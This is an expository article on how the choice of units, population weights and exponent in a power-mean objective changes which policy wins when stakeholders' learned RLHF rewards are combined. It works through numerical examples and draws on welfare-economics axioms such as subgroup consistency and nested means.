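# Choosing the units and population weights when a power mean combines stakeholders' rewards

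## Rewards, units, weights and the power mean

A power mean is an average that can give extra importance to low values. Economists use power means to judge how well a policy serves a whole population, and AI researchers use them to train systems for people who want different things. Each party has a reward, a number that measures how well the system serves that party. The power mean combines these rewards into a single score, which training can then raise. Someone must first decide who the parties are (persons, demographic groups, countries, hospitals) and how much each counts. Either decision can change which system scores highest, even if nobody's opinion of any system changes.

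### How a language model learns from comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of writing, and then train it on examples of good answers that people have written. They usually then tune it on people's judgements of its answers, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say the main reason for this extra stage is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

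The developer first recruits annotators, who see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. In Liu and colleagues' running example, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check recent sources. The annotator prefers the second answer.

Next, a reward model learns to predict such choices. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number r for each answer. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The annotator then prefers A 50% of the time when r(A) − r(B) is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

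Finally, the developer tunes the language model to make high-reward answers more likely. The model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. A penalty for differing too much from the earlier model limits how much the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### When annotators disagree

Giving each answer a single reward makes sense if annotators want the same thing and disagree only by mistake. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. Where the disagreement is real, fitting the reward model amounts to applying a voting rule that nobody chose. They present a theorem that, in the idealised case of unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer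 any score, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. This rule favours answers that most people find acceptable, but the pooled data no longer show which annotators preferred which answers.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use an example with three answers to show the harm of pooling people's choices. Half of the population gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. If the developer discards the record of who made which choice, each pair of answers splits the population evenly and the reward model gives all three the same score. The scores then don't identify B as the compromise, and a chance imbalance in the data may make A or C score highest, which would leave half of the people with a reward of 0. Separate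 reward models for the two halves would show that B gives everyone 1/2.

In this example a developer who cares only about the average loses nothing, because all three answers average 1/2. But pooling can mislead that developer in other cases, because a choice shows which answer someone prefers but little about how strongly. For example, everyone in one population might be indifferent between A and B, while in another a third of the people favour A by 10 and the rest favour B by 1.1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins almost exactly half of the comparisons in both populations, even though A is better on average by 2.6 in the second.

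Keeping annotators' preferences separate also requires more data from each annotator. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposite views, so it cannot support any objective that favors broad approval. Two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) stress in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that better data do not settle how to combine the preferences, so someone still has to choose a rule.

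### The weighted power mean

Suppose the developer has a separate reward for each of several units. A unit is any entity whose reward enters the objective as one number, and the units form a partition of the population if each person belongs to exactly one of them. Write u_i for the reward that a policy gives to unit i, and w_i for that unit's population weight, its share of a total weight of 1. The weighted power mean, as Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, defines it for groups, is

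M_p(u; w) = (w_1 u_1^p + w_2 u_2^p + … + w_n u_n^p)^(1/p)

The power mean raises each reward to the power p, takes the weighted average, then raises the result to the power 1/p. The exponent p sets the inequality aversion, the extra concern for units with low rewards, which grows as p falls below 1. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted average. At p = 0 it would require dividing by zero, but its limit as p approaches 0 is the weighted geometric mean, the product of the terms u_i^(w_i). As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest reward of any unit. Choosing the policy with the highest such minimum is the max-min objective. Cousins derives the power means with p ≤ 1 from a short list of axioms.

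Two units with a weight of 1/2 each are enough to show the effect of p. One policy gives them rewards of 8 and 2, and another gives each of them 4.5.

| p | ε = 1 − p | Result | Rewards 8 and 2 | Rewards 4.5 and 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | average | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1 | geometric mean | 4 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 2 | harmonic mean | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| −∞ | ∞ | minimum | 2 | 4.5 |

The unequal policy scores higher on the average and lower on every other row. The two policies tie at p = 1/2. The ε column gives the economist Anthony Atkinson's parameter, which economists usually use to express inequality aversion. A value of 0 means no aversion, and higher values mean more.

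Evidence on how much p matters in practice is mixed. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model to write statements that small groups of British participants could agree on. For each of 16 candidate statements, a reward model predicted how far each participant would agree, a power mean combined the predictions, and the top statement went to the group. Another experiment varied p and found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest agreement. By contrast, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that small changes in p sometimes lead to dramatically different policies. Both findings can be right, because p matters only if the options trade one unit's reward against another's, and 16 statements that one model drafted from the same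 few opinions may not have differed much in that way.

Because a policy produces many answers, the result can also depend on whether rewards are averaged before or after the power mean is applied. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an answer worth 8 to the first unit and 2 to the second, and an answer worth 2 to the first and 8 to the second. Each unit's expected reward is 5, so the power mean of the expected rewards is 5 for any p. But each answer has a geometric mean of 4, so the expected geometric mean is 4. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging first when the policy will run many times and the rewards add up, and applying the power mean to each run when only a single run matters.

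### What the formula asks of the rewards

The power mean needs positive rewards. When p is zero or below, a single unit with a reward of zero makes the whole score zero, and powers of negative rewards may be undefined. The rewards must also be on a shared scale. A 4 has to mean the same for one person as for another, or there is no fact about which of them is worse off. Bakker and colleagues say they assume a shared scale "for simplicity".

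Rewards learned from comparisons meet neither condition by themselves. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change its predictions. Learned rewards therefore have no natural zero, but the power mean depends on where the zero is. With the rewards in the table, the geometric mean is 4.5 for the equal policy and 4 for the unequal one. After adding 10 to every reward, it is 14.5 for the equal policy and about 14.7 for the unequal one, so the ranking reverses. Zhong and colleagues add a constant large enough to make all rewards positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. The larger the constant, the more the power mean behaves like a plain average, so a developer who adds a large one for safety loses much of the inequality aversion that p was meant to supply.

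The size of a reward gap is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the gap by a number representing the annotator's reliability, and the annotator's choices reveal only this product. An annotator with strong preferences who chooses a little carelessly can therefore make the same choices as a careful annotator with mild preferences.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose what has become a common alternative, an exponential mean. For N units of equal weight it is

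Agg_α(r) = (1/α) log( (e^(α r_1) + … + e^(α r_N)) / N )

At α = 0 this function is by definition the plain average, and it approaches the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity, so α has much the same effect as p. Rewards may be negative. Adding 10 to every reward raises the result by 10 for every policy, so the ranking stays the same.

However, the exponential mean is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, unlike the power mean. At α = −0.1, the exponential mean of 8 and 2 is about 4.56, just above 4.5. If all the rewards are doubled, it is about 8.3, well below 9, so the ranking reverses. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the ranking as doubling α. A developer who trusts the zero of the scale but not the size of its steps has a reason to use the power mean, and one who trusts the steps but not the zero has a reason to use the exponential mean. The exponential mean is the logarithm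 of a power mean of the exponentiated rewards e^r, with α as the exponent. Population weights can replace the equal shares 1/N in it, as they can in the power mean.

Neither formula solves the harder problem that separate comparisons leave each unit's rewards with their own unknown constant. The exponential mean's ranking of policies is unaffected by a constant only if it is the same for everyone. Adding 5 to the second unit's rewards alone would not contradict any of its comparisons, but the unequal policy would then give 8 and 7 and the equal one 4.5 and 9.5, so the max-min objective would switch from the equal policy to the unequal one. The plain average would still rank the policies the same way, because each policy gains the same amount. Inequality aversion requires information about how well off each unit is, which comparisons between answers do not contain.

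So developers bring it in from elsewhere. One method, which Park and colleagues mention, subtracts from each unit's reward the lowest value that the unit could receive, as in John Nash's bargaining theory. This cancels the unknown constants, but it also sets each unit's worst case to zero, however bad or tolerable that case is. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) avoids learned reward levels. It scores a model from 0 to 1 by how closely its answers match those predicted for a group from survey data. Every group then has the same zero and the same maximum, but treating a score of 0.6 as equally good for two different groups is still a judgement.

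### The four choices in any such objective

An objective based on a power mean or an exponential mean requires four separate choices: the unit, the within-group summary, the weights, and the exponent p (or α). Papers often discuss the exponent at length and cover the other three choices in a sentence.

Researchers have used or proposed several kinds of unit:

- Persons. Bakker and colleagues give each participant in a discussion a separate place in the power mean.
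- Demographic groups. One of the two survey datasets in the work of Srewa and colleagues divides people by demographic traits within a country.
- Clusters of annotators. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the max-min objective to sub-populations of annotators, each with its own reward model. A latent cluster is one that an algorithm infers from the annotators' answers, with no label supplied in advance.
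- Countries, which are the units in the other dataset that Srewa and colleagues use.
- Clients, the participants in federated learning. A client can be a phone, a hospital or a country. It keeps its data and sends only results to a central server.

If a unit contains more than one person, some rule has to combine its members' rewards into one number. This rule is usually a plain average, which hides inequality within the group. Two members with rewards of 9 and 1 count the same as two members with 5 each, however low p is. The averaging can also be hard to see. For example, Zhong and colleagues allow a party to be a stakeholder group whose members all contribute comparisons to one dataset. Fitting a single reward model to that dataset pools the members' disagreements exactly as ordinary RLHF pools everyone's, so the problem that separate rewards were supposed to solve recurs within each group.

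The two obvious choices are size-proportional weighting, where each unit's weight is its share of the population, and group-equal weighting, where every unit has the same weight however many people it contains. The two are identical when each unit is one person. Zhong and colleagues weight their parties equally and call that a normative choice. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) similarly point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that uniform weights on individuals reflect a view about how to distribute benefits, even though they look neutral.

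A developer can postpone choosing the exponent p. Kim and colleagues compute a small portfolio of policies such that, for every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy comes close to the best possible score. An organisation can then compare the policies' effects on the people it serves before choosing one. But the method starts from a fixed list of N stakeholders, each with a weight of 1/N, and a different list could produce a different portfolio.

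## One population divided in three ways

The list of units can determine which of two policies is chosen, as in this example of 100 people. They fall into three cells, R with 60 people and S and T with 20 each. Policy X gives everyone in R and S a reward of 8 and everyone in T a reward of 2. Policy Y gives everyone a reward of 6.

Suppose first that each person is a unit with a weight of 1/100. At p = 1, X scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 and beats Y. At p = −1, X scores 1/(0.8/8 + 0.2/2) = 5, so Y wins. The winner changes at about p = −0.07.

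Now suppose the developer sorts the people into two groups, averages the rewards within each group, and takes the power mean of the two averages. There are three ways to make two groups without splitting a cell, and each could match a different trait on record, such as language, age or region. The table gives X's score for each grouping. Y always scores 6, so X wins whenever it scores above 6.

| Units | X's rewards | Size-proportional, p = 1 | Size-proportional, p = −1 | Group-equal, p = 1 | Group-equal, p = −1 | Minimum |
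|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 persons | 8 (80 people), 2 (20 people) | 6.8 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 | 2 |
| R and S+T | 8 and 5 | 6.8 | 6.45 | 6.5 | 6.15 | 5 |
| R+T and S | 6.5 and 8 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 7.25 | 7.17 | 6.5 |
| R+S and T | 8 and 2 | 6.8 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 2 |

If the groups are R and S+T, T is grouped with an equal number of people who have 8, so the objective contains only their joint average of 5. With size-proportional weights, X wins at p = −1, and Y doesn't overtake it until p falls to about −3.8.

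If the groups are R+T and S, X's averages are 6.5 and 8. Any weighted mean of two numbers above 6 is also above 6, so X wins for every p and any weights. A developer might adopt the max-min objective to protect the people the system serves worst, but with this partition the developer would still choose the policy that leaves 20 people with a reward of 2.

Everyone in each group has the same reward here, so grouping R with S and weighting groups by size gives the same scores as treating each person separately. For the same two policies, with size-proportional weights, Y takes over at p = −0.07, at p = −3.8 or never, depending on the partition. Without knowing the partition, one can therefore infer little from p about how much an objective protects badly served people.

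Group-equal weighting makes even the plain average depend on the partition. With size-proportional weights, the average is always 6.8, because each person counts equally however the developer sorts them. With equal group weights, it is 6.5, 7.25 or 5. If the groups are R+S and T, each person in T counts four times as much as anyone else, and Y wins even without inequality aversion. If the groups are R+T and S, the people in S get the extra weight, although they already have 8.

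### Why averaging within groups hides inequality

Jensen's inequality explains the difference. If the graph of a function curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average. At p = −1 the function is 1/u. For S+T, the average of 1/8 and 1/2 is 0.3125, but 1 divided by the average reward of 5 is 0.2. With a population share of 0.4, the group contributes 0.125 to the sum if the reciprocals are averaged and 0.08 if the rewards are averaged first. R adds 0.075 either way. The sums are 0.2 and 0.155, and their reciprocals are the scores of 5 and 6.45.

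Using individual rewards lowers the score for every p below 1. When p is negative, u^p curves upwards, so individual rewards make the sum larger, and the final power 1/p turns a larger sum into a lower score. When p is between 0 and 1, u^p curves downwards, so individual rewards make the sum smaller, and the final power turns a smaller sum into a lower score. At p = 0, the logarithm replaces u^p and also curves downwards, so the score is again lower.

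Splitting groups can therefore lower a policy's score but never raise it, if the weights are size-proportional, the summary is the plain average and p is below 1. At p = −1, X scores 6.8 with the whole population as one group, 6.45 with R and S+T, and 5 with R, S and T separate. Dividing the cells into individuals changes nothing further. Y has no inequality, so it scores 6 at every step. Coarse groups thus favour policies whose inequality lies inside the groups. This rule does not hold with group-equal weights. Splitting R+S into R and S then raises X's score at p = −1 from 3.2 to 4, because the two well-served cells now hold two thirds of the weight instead of half.

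A developer can make the score independent of the partition by using the same exponent within groups as across them and weighting each group in proportion to its size. At p = −1, the summary for S+T is the harmonic mean of 8 and 2, which is 3.2, and X scores 1/(0.6/8 + 0.4/3.2) = 5. For R+T, the summary is about 4.57, and X again scores 1/(0.8/4.57 + 0.2/8) = 5. The scores match because a group with population share w and power mean s contributes w × s^p, which is what its members would contribute in total as separate units, so the sum over groups equals the sum over persons.

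This repair fails with group-equal weights, under which X scores 4.57, 5.82 and 3.2 for the three partitions at p = −1. It also requires knowing how rewards vary within each group, which a single reward model for the whole group does not show.

### What the axioms protect

The theorem that singles out power means does not rule out any of these partitions. Cousins assumes eight axioms about a function that takes a list of rewards and weights and returns a score:

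- Strict monotonicity: if all rewards are positive, raising one of them raises the score.
- Weighted symmetry: reordering the units, along with their rewards and weights, changes nothing.
- Weighted decomposability: splitting a unit into parts with the same reward and the same total weight changes nothing.
- Continuity: the score does not jump as rewards change gradually.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: if a unit has the same reward under two policies, the level of that reward does not affect which policy ranks higher.
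- Multiplicative linearity: doubling every reward doubles the score.
- Unit scale: if every reward is 1, so is the score.
- Weak transfer principle: if the best-off and worst-off units differ, some transfer from one to the other, with the weighted total unchanged, does not lower welfare.

The first seven axioms imply that the function is a power mean for some p, and the eighth restricts p to 1 or below. The minimum is not strictly monotonic, because raising any reward other than the lowest leaves it unchanged.

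Cousins calls weighted symmetry and weighted decomposability "so natural, it would be perverse not to assume them", and proves that together they are equivalent to requiring the same score for any two populations with the same total weight at each level of reward. With individual persons as the units, X has a total weight of 0.8 at reward 8 and 0.2 at reward 2. A developer can therefore split R+S into R and S, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, without changing the score of 5.

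But weighted decomposability doesn't cover the split of S+T into S and T, because the parts have rewards of 8 and 2 where the whole had 5. Averaging has already moved weight from 8 and 2 to 5 before the power mean is applied, and the axioms concern only what happens afterwards. They also take the weights as given. When a developer with group-equal weights splits R+S, the total weight of its members rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the condition for weighted decomposability does not hold. This increase can also tempt a group to split deliberately. Whether two cells have the same reward also depends on the policy. R and S match under X and Y, but a third policy could treat them very differently, and combining them would then hide the difference.

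The transfer principle, when applied to groups, also misses differences within them. Suppose the groups are R+T and S, and X changes so that each person in S loses 1 and the 20 units go to R, where each person gains 1/3. The better-off group has given to the worse-off one, so at p = −1 the size-proportional score rises from 6.75 to 6.80. But people with 8 have given to other people with 8, and those with 2 have received nothing. With persons as units, the score falls from 5 to 4.99.

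### Consistency between the parts and the whole

Economists who measure poverty have a separate axiom, subgroup consistency, for how groups relate to the whole. As Foster and Shorrocks (1991) define it in *Subgroup Consistent Poverty Indices*, it requires overall poverty to fall whenever poverty falls in one subgroup and stays the same outside it. For welfare, the corresponding requirement is that overall welfare rises if one group's welfare rises and the others' stays the same. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) justify the axiom on practical grounds in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, because a government that reduces poverty in one region should not see its national figure get worse as a result.

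Some natural measures fail this test. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, gives the example of the average income of the poorest fifth, which can rise in every region of a country and still fall nationally. Suppose a country has two regions of five people. In one, the two poorest have incomes of 1 and 4, and in the other the poorest has 10. Everyone else has 20. The poorest fifth is one person in each region and two people nationally. If a policy changes the 1 and 4 to 2 and 2, and the 10 to 11, the regional averages for the poorest fifth rise from 1 to 2 and from 10 to 11, but the national average falls from 2.5 to 2.

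Power means over persons avoid this problem. The same book reports that they are the only summaries of an income distribution that do, given some other basic properties. The minimum satisfies only a weaker version of the requirement. If one group's minimum rises and the others stay the same, the overall minimum cannot fall, but it may stay the same.

Whether a two-level objective satisfies subgroup consistency depends on how one measures a group's welfare. If the measure is the group's average and the objective uses those averages, the objective is consistent for the groups in the chosen partition under any positive weights, whether size-proportional or equal. It can fail if one measures each group's welfare with the same inequality aversion as the whole. Take the groups R+T and S under policy X, and suppose a change lowers each reward in R from 8 to 7 and raises each reward in T from 2 to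 4. The harmonic mean of R+T rises from 4.57 to 5.89, so by that measure the group is better off. But its average falls from 6.5 to 6.25, and the objective at p = −1 with size-proportional weights falls from 6.75 to 6.54. Using one exponent throughout, with size-proportional weights, prevents this for every partition.

Inequality measures need a narrower version of the axiom than welfare measures do, because a rise in one group's average can also change the gap between groups. Anthony Shorrocks used such a version in 1988 to characterise a family of inequality measures. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* states that if group sizes and average incomes stay fixed, and inequality rises in one group without falling in any other, overall inequality should rise. The Atkinson index, which is 1 minus the ratio of the power mean to the plain average, satisfies this condition.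 The Gini coefficient, probably the best-known measure of inequality, can violate it when the groups' income ranges overlap.

Replication invariance is a weaker requirement, that copying the whole population any number of times leaves the evaluation unchanged. Size-proportional weights satisfy it because copying everyone preserves each group's share. Group-equal weights also satisfy it, whether the copies join the original groups or form a duplicate set of groups. Both results hold whether rewards within groups are combined by a plain average or a power mean. A developer therefore cannot use the axiom to choose between the two weightings, but it does rule out objectives that add up rewards without dividing by the number of people.

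Even this axiom is open to dispute when populations change. Foster and colleagues note that in Sub-Saharan Africa the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 53.4% in 1981 to 50.9% in 2005, while their number rose from 212 million to 388 million. A measure that satisfies replication invariance shows an improvement, and people who work directly with the poor may reasonably disagree. The economist Ravi Kanbur raised a harder case, in which the poverty rate falls because poor people die sooner than others. A milder form of this problem can arise when people stop using a system. If the 20 people in T give up on it, X's score at p = −1 rises from 5 to 8, although nobody is better served.

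### When groups are supposed to matter

The arguments so far favour one exponent applied to persons, which makes the partition irrelevant. Amartya Sen has objected to this kind of irrelevance. As Foster and colleagues report, Sen argued in 2006 that subgroup consistency is too demanding, partly because it applies to every way of dividing a population, whether or not the division has any social meaning. The axiom treats a division by race the same as a division by day of birth, so a measure that satisfies it cannot reflect special concern about race. Sen and James Foster also discuss the objection in their 1997 book.

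Foster and colleagues reply that Sen's real complaint is about judging people by one quantity, such as income, and treating everyone with the same amount alike. They see this as a reason to measure more aspects of people's lives while keeping subgroup consistency. The reply is persuasive if group membership matters because it brings other disadvantages, such as worse health or exclusion from jobs, since each person's measure of welfare could include these. But it doesn't address the view that a gap between groups is bad in itself.

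*Social Groups and Economic Poverty* (Subramanian, 2004) proves that no poverty index can treat persons symmetrically, fall when the gap between groups narrows, and also fall whenever a poor person's income rises. Take four poor people with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40, divided into two groups. In one society the groups are (10, 20) and (30, 40), and in another they are (10, 30) and (20, 40). An index that treats persons symmetrically must give both societies the same poverty level, because the incomes are identical. An index that falls when the gap between groups narrows must rank the second society as less poor.

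Averaging within groups makes the result reflect gaps between groups. At p = −1, the power mean of the group averages is 21 in the first society and 24 in the second, while the power mean over the four persons is 19.2 in both. Anyone who cares about gaps between groups therefore needs a measure that depends on how the population is divided. That dependence becomes a defect when the groups are merely the ones that happened to be in the data.

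Group equality can also conflict with equality between persons. In another of Subramanian's examples, the groups begin with incomes of (10, 25) and (15, 30), and the person with 25 gives 5 to the person with 15. Both now have 20, so inequality between persons has fallen. But the donor belonged to the poorer group, so the gap between the group averages has widened, from 17.5 and 22.5 to 15 and 25. Subramanian proves that no poverty index that respects clear improvements in poor people's incomes can count every such transfer between poor people, and also every narrowing of the gap between groups, as an improvement.

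Subramanian defends giving up symmetry on the grounds that a society may want to favour members of a historically oppressed group, which it cannot do if group membership must count for nothing. This is a reason to choose the partition deliberately rather than for the developer's convenience. It also depends on being able to sort people into separate groups, which is harder when the relevant traits overlap.

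### Separate aversion within and between groups

There is a middle course between ignoring groups and ignoring everyone inside them. Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, propose a nested mean, a power mean of power means with a separate degree of inequality aversion at each level. For a group j with m members whose incomes are x_j1 to x_jm, the within-group summary is

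s_j = ( (x_j1^(1−ω) + … + x_jm^(1−ω)) / m )^(1/(1−ω))

and the welfare of n groups is

W = ( (s_1^(1−β) + … + s_n^(1−β)) / n )^(1/(1−β))

The parameter ω (omega) sets the aversion to inequality within groups, and β (beta) sets the aversion to inequality between them. Both are on Atkinson's scale, so the exponents are 1 − ω and 1 − β, with the geometric mean as the limit when either parameter is 1. Fleurbaey and colleagues require β ≥ ω ≥ 0. If both are 0, W is the average income. If they are equal and positive, W is an ordinary power mean over persons. If ω is 0 and β is positive, W depends on incomes only through group averages, so inequality within groups has no effect. The usual practice of averaging within groups is therefore the nested mean with ω at its lowest allowed value.

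The next table applies the nested mean to policy X with β = 2, which corresponds to p = −1 across groups. It uses size-proportional weights instead of the equal weights in the formula.

| ω | R and S+T | R+T and S | R+S and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.45 | 6.75 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.10 | 6.43 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.71 | 6.01 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

As ω rises, the three partitions give more similar scores, and they coincide when ω reaches β. Y overtakes X at an ω of about 0.63 when the groups are R and S+T, and at an ω just above 1 when they are R+T and S. A developer who wants to give groups some priority can therefore make the choice of groups matter less by raising ω, but has to learn something about inequality within the groups.

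Fleurbaey and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement. First, they attribute the special interest in gaps by race or gender to a widespread feeling that such inequalities are particularly unfair. Second, they object that research on equality of opportunity, which compares people according to circumstances outside their control, has often ignored inequality within groups altogether. Recorded traits never capture all the relevant circumstances, so some of the inequality within a group also comes from unchosen disadvantages and deserves some weight.

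Their main axiom compares two transfers of the same amount to the same well-off member of an advantaged group. One donor is a poorer member of that group. The other has the same rank within a disadvantaged group and is poorer still. The axiom requires the transfer between groups to reduce welfare more. An ordinary power mean over persons with p below 1 already meets this modest requirement, because taking from the poorer donor does more harm. The axiom therefore permits extra concern about groups, but a separate argument has to establish how much β should exceed ω.

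The formula also depends on how the groups are weighted. Fleurbaey and colleagues assume that all groups have the same size and treat them as equally important. For groups of different sizes, they suggest rescaling each one to a common size while keeping its income distribution, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. Under this group-equal weighting, setting β = ω = 2 in the example of 100 people would give the earlier scores of 4.57, 5.82 and 3.2, and the nested mean would no longer reduce to a power mean over persons.

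People can also apply different degrees of aversion at levels other than groups. Berger and Emmerling (2020), in *Welfare as Equity Equivalents*, study inequality across individuals, time and possible states of the world in a single framework, and prove that the order of aggregation affects the result. For example, the score of the earlier policy that chose at random between two answers depended on whether averaging came before or after the power mean. A nested objective therefore requires choosing which level comes first, as well as the exponents.

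Some people might instead think that inequality within a country is worse than inequality between countries, for example because solidarity is weaker across borders. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Unequal inequality aversion within and among countries and generations*, show that this preference is difficult to build into a measure of social welfare, except in a limited way that starts from a specific kind of similarity between countries. In some relevant cases, the measure must even have greater inequality aversion across countries than within them.

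The nested mean shows how this can happen. If persons are weighted equally, an extra unit of income for someone with income x, in a country whose summary is s, raises the mean in proportion to s^(ω−β) × x^(−ω). With ω = 2 and β = 0, only inequality within countries matters, and this expression becomes (s/x)². Suppose s is 8 in a rich country and 4 in a poor one. Taking a small unit from someone with 4 in the rich country lowers the mean in proportion to (8/4)² = 4. On the same scale, giving it to a compatriot with 6 restores (8/6)², or about 1.78, for a net loss of 2.22. Giving it to someone with 6 in the poor country restores (4/6)², or about 0.44, for a net loss of 3.56.

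So the measure ranks the cross-border transfer as worse, which is the opposite of what the priority on domestic inequality was meant to achieve. β would have to be larger than ω to make this transfer less objectionable than the domestic one. But the same change would make a transfer from a poor person in the poor country to a richer person in the rich one count as worse because it crosses the border.

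## How weights and inequality aversion combine

Once the units are fixed, a developer can give a badly served group more influence on the objective by raising its weight or lowering p. At some reward levels the two changes have the same effect, but at others one of them has no effect.

### A unit's marginal influence

Suppose the reward of unit i rises slightly while all other rewards stay the same. The sum inside the power mean, w_1 u_1^p + … + w_n u_n^p, then changes at the rate p × w_i × u_i^(p−1). Taking the power 1/p multiplies this rate by 1/p and by M^(1−p), where M is the power mean itself. The p and the 1/p cancel, which leaves the formula that Cousins gives:

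∂M/∂u_i = w_i × u_i^(p−1) × M^(1−p)

The last factor is the same for every unit, so the influence of one unit relative to another depends only on w_i × u_i^(p−1). The developer chooses the weight w_i, and u_i^(p−1) is the extra priority for low rewards. This priority is 1 for every unit at p = 1, 1/u_i at p = 0 and 1/u_i² at p = −1. A unit with half the reward of another therefore gets the same priority at p = 1, twice the priority at p = 0 and four times at p = −1.

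In the population of 100 people, policy X gives group R+S (weight 0.8) a reward of 8 and group T (weight 0.2) a reward of 2. T's influence relative to R+S is 0.25 × 4^(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 1, 1 at p = 0 and 4 at p = −1. At p = −1, one more point for T is worth as much as four more points for R+S.

Group-equal weights multiply each of these ratios by 4, giving 1, 4 and 16. Lowering p by one would have the same effect, but only because the rewards of 8 and 2 also differ by a factor of 4. If T had a reward of 4, a developer would have to lower p by two to get the same effect. If both groups had the same reward, no change in p could replace the change in weights.

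### The weight that T needs

Marginal influence describes small changes, and it can mislead when policies are far apart. At p = 0, T and R+S have equal influence under X. Moving to policy Y, which gives everyone 6, raises T's reward by 4 and lowers that of R+S by 2. X still scores slightly higher than Y, 6.06 to 6, because T's priority shrinks as its reward rises from 2 to 6. Relying only on the marginal influences at X would wrongly favor Y.

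Comparing the full scores shows that, except at p = 0, Y wins when T's weight is above (8^p − 6^p)/(8^p − 2^p). *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proves that moving weight from one unit to another always moves the power mean in the same direction, so there is only one such threshold. The table also gives X's score for two different weights on T.

| p | Weight T needs for Y to win | X's score, T has 0.2 | X's score, T has 0.5 |
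|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 1/3 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 0 | above 0.208 | 6.06 | 4 |
| −1 | above 1/9 | 5 | 3.2 |
| −2 | above 0.052 | 4 | 2.74 |
| −5 | above 0.0031 | 2.76 | 2.30 |
| −10 | above 0.000016 | 2.35 | 2.14 |
| −∞ | any positive weight | 2 | 2 |

The weights matter less as p falls. Raising T's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers X's score by 1.8 at p = −1, by about 0.2 at p = −10 and not at all in the max-min limit. A developer who has settled on the max-min objective doesn't need to choose between size-proportional and group-equal weights, since both give the same answer.

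The partition still has its full effect under max-min, since X still wins if the groups are R+T and S. A group with zero weight drops out of the power mean at every finite p, but a group with a weight of one in a million can decide the max-min choice. The only weighting decision left under max-min is which groups to list separately.

A small weight also doesn't make it less important to measure a group's reward accurately. When p is −1 and T's reward is close to zero, the score is roughly that reward divided by T's weight, so a small error in the reward is multiplied by 5 if the weight is 0.2 and by 100 if it is 0.01. Cousins calls this dependence on the smallest weight initially surprising. It arises because, when p ≤ 0, even a group with a tiny weight can bring the score to zero, and the score falls more steeply near zero reward when the group's weight is smaller.

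The problem is worst near p = 0. Cousins simulated a majority with an average reward of 0.999 and a minority with 0.001, drew 100 noisy measurements for each, and repeated this 5,000 times. At p = 0, the estimates of the score became extremely scattered as the minority's weight approached zero. The worst-case bound on the number of samples at p = 0 grows as the error tolerance to the power −2/w, where w is the smallest weight. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the bound by 64 if w is 1/3 and by about a million if w is 1/10, compared with 4 for a plain average.

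### Why one trade-off cannot separate p from the weights

Suppose three designers are each indifferent between X and Y. One uses p = 1 and gives T a weight of 1/3, a second uses p = 0 and a weight of 0.208, and the third uses p = −1 and a weight of 1/9. An observer who sees only this indifference has one equation with two unknowns, p and the weight, and can't tell whether a designer dislikes inequality or favours T.

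A different trade-off can distinguish the designers. Suppose a policy gives R+S a reward of 2 and T a reward of 8. The designer with p = 1 values it the same as a reward of 4 for everyone, compared with 2.67 for the designer with p = 0 and 2.18 for the designer with p = −1. Only the first would therefore prefer this policy to a reward of 3 for everyone. Trade-offs near equality are especially useful for inferring weights, because u_i^(p−1) is then nearly the same for every unit and p has little effect on their relative influence.

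It may not be possible to tell from a finished system whether its designer favoured a group through inequality aversion or through the weights. If a designer can mix policies at random, the policy with the highest power mean of expected rewards also maximises a plain weighted average of them, with weights proportional to w_i × u_i^(p−1) at that policy. Suppose maximising an objective with p = −1 and size-proportional weights gives rewards of 8 and 2. A designer with no inequality aversion and a weight of 0.8 on T could have chosen the same policy.

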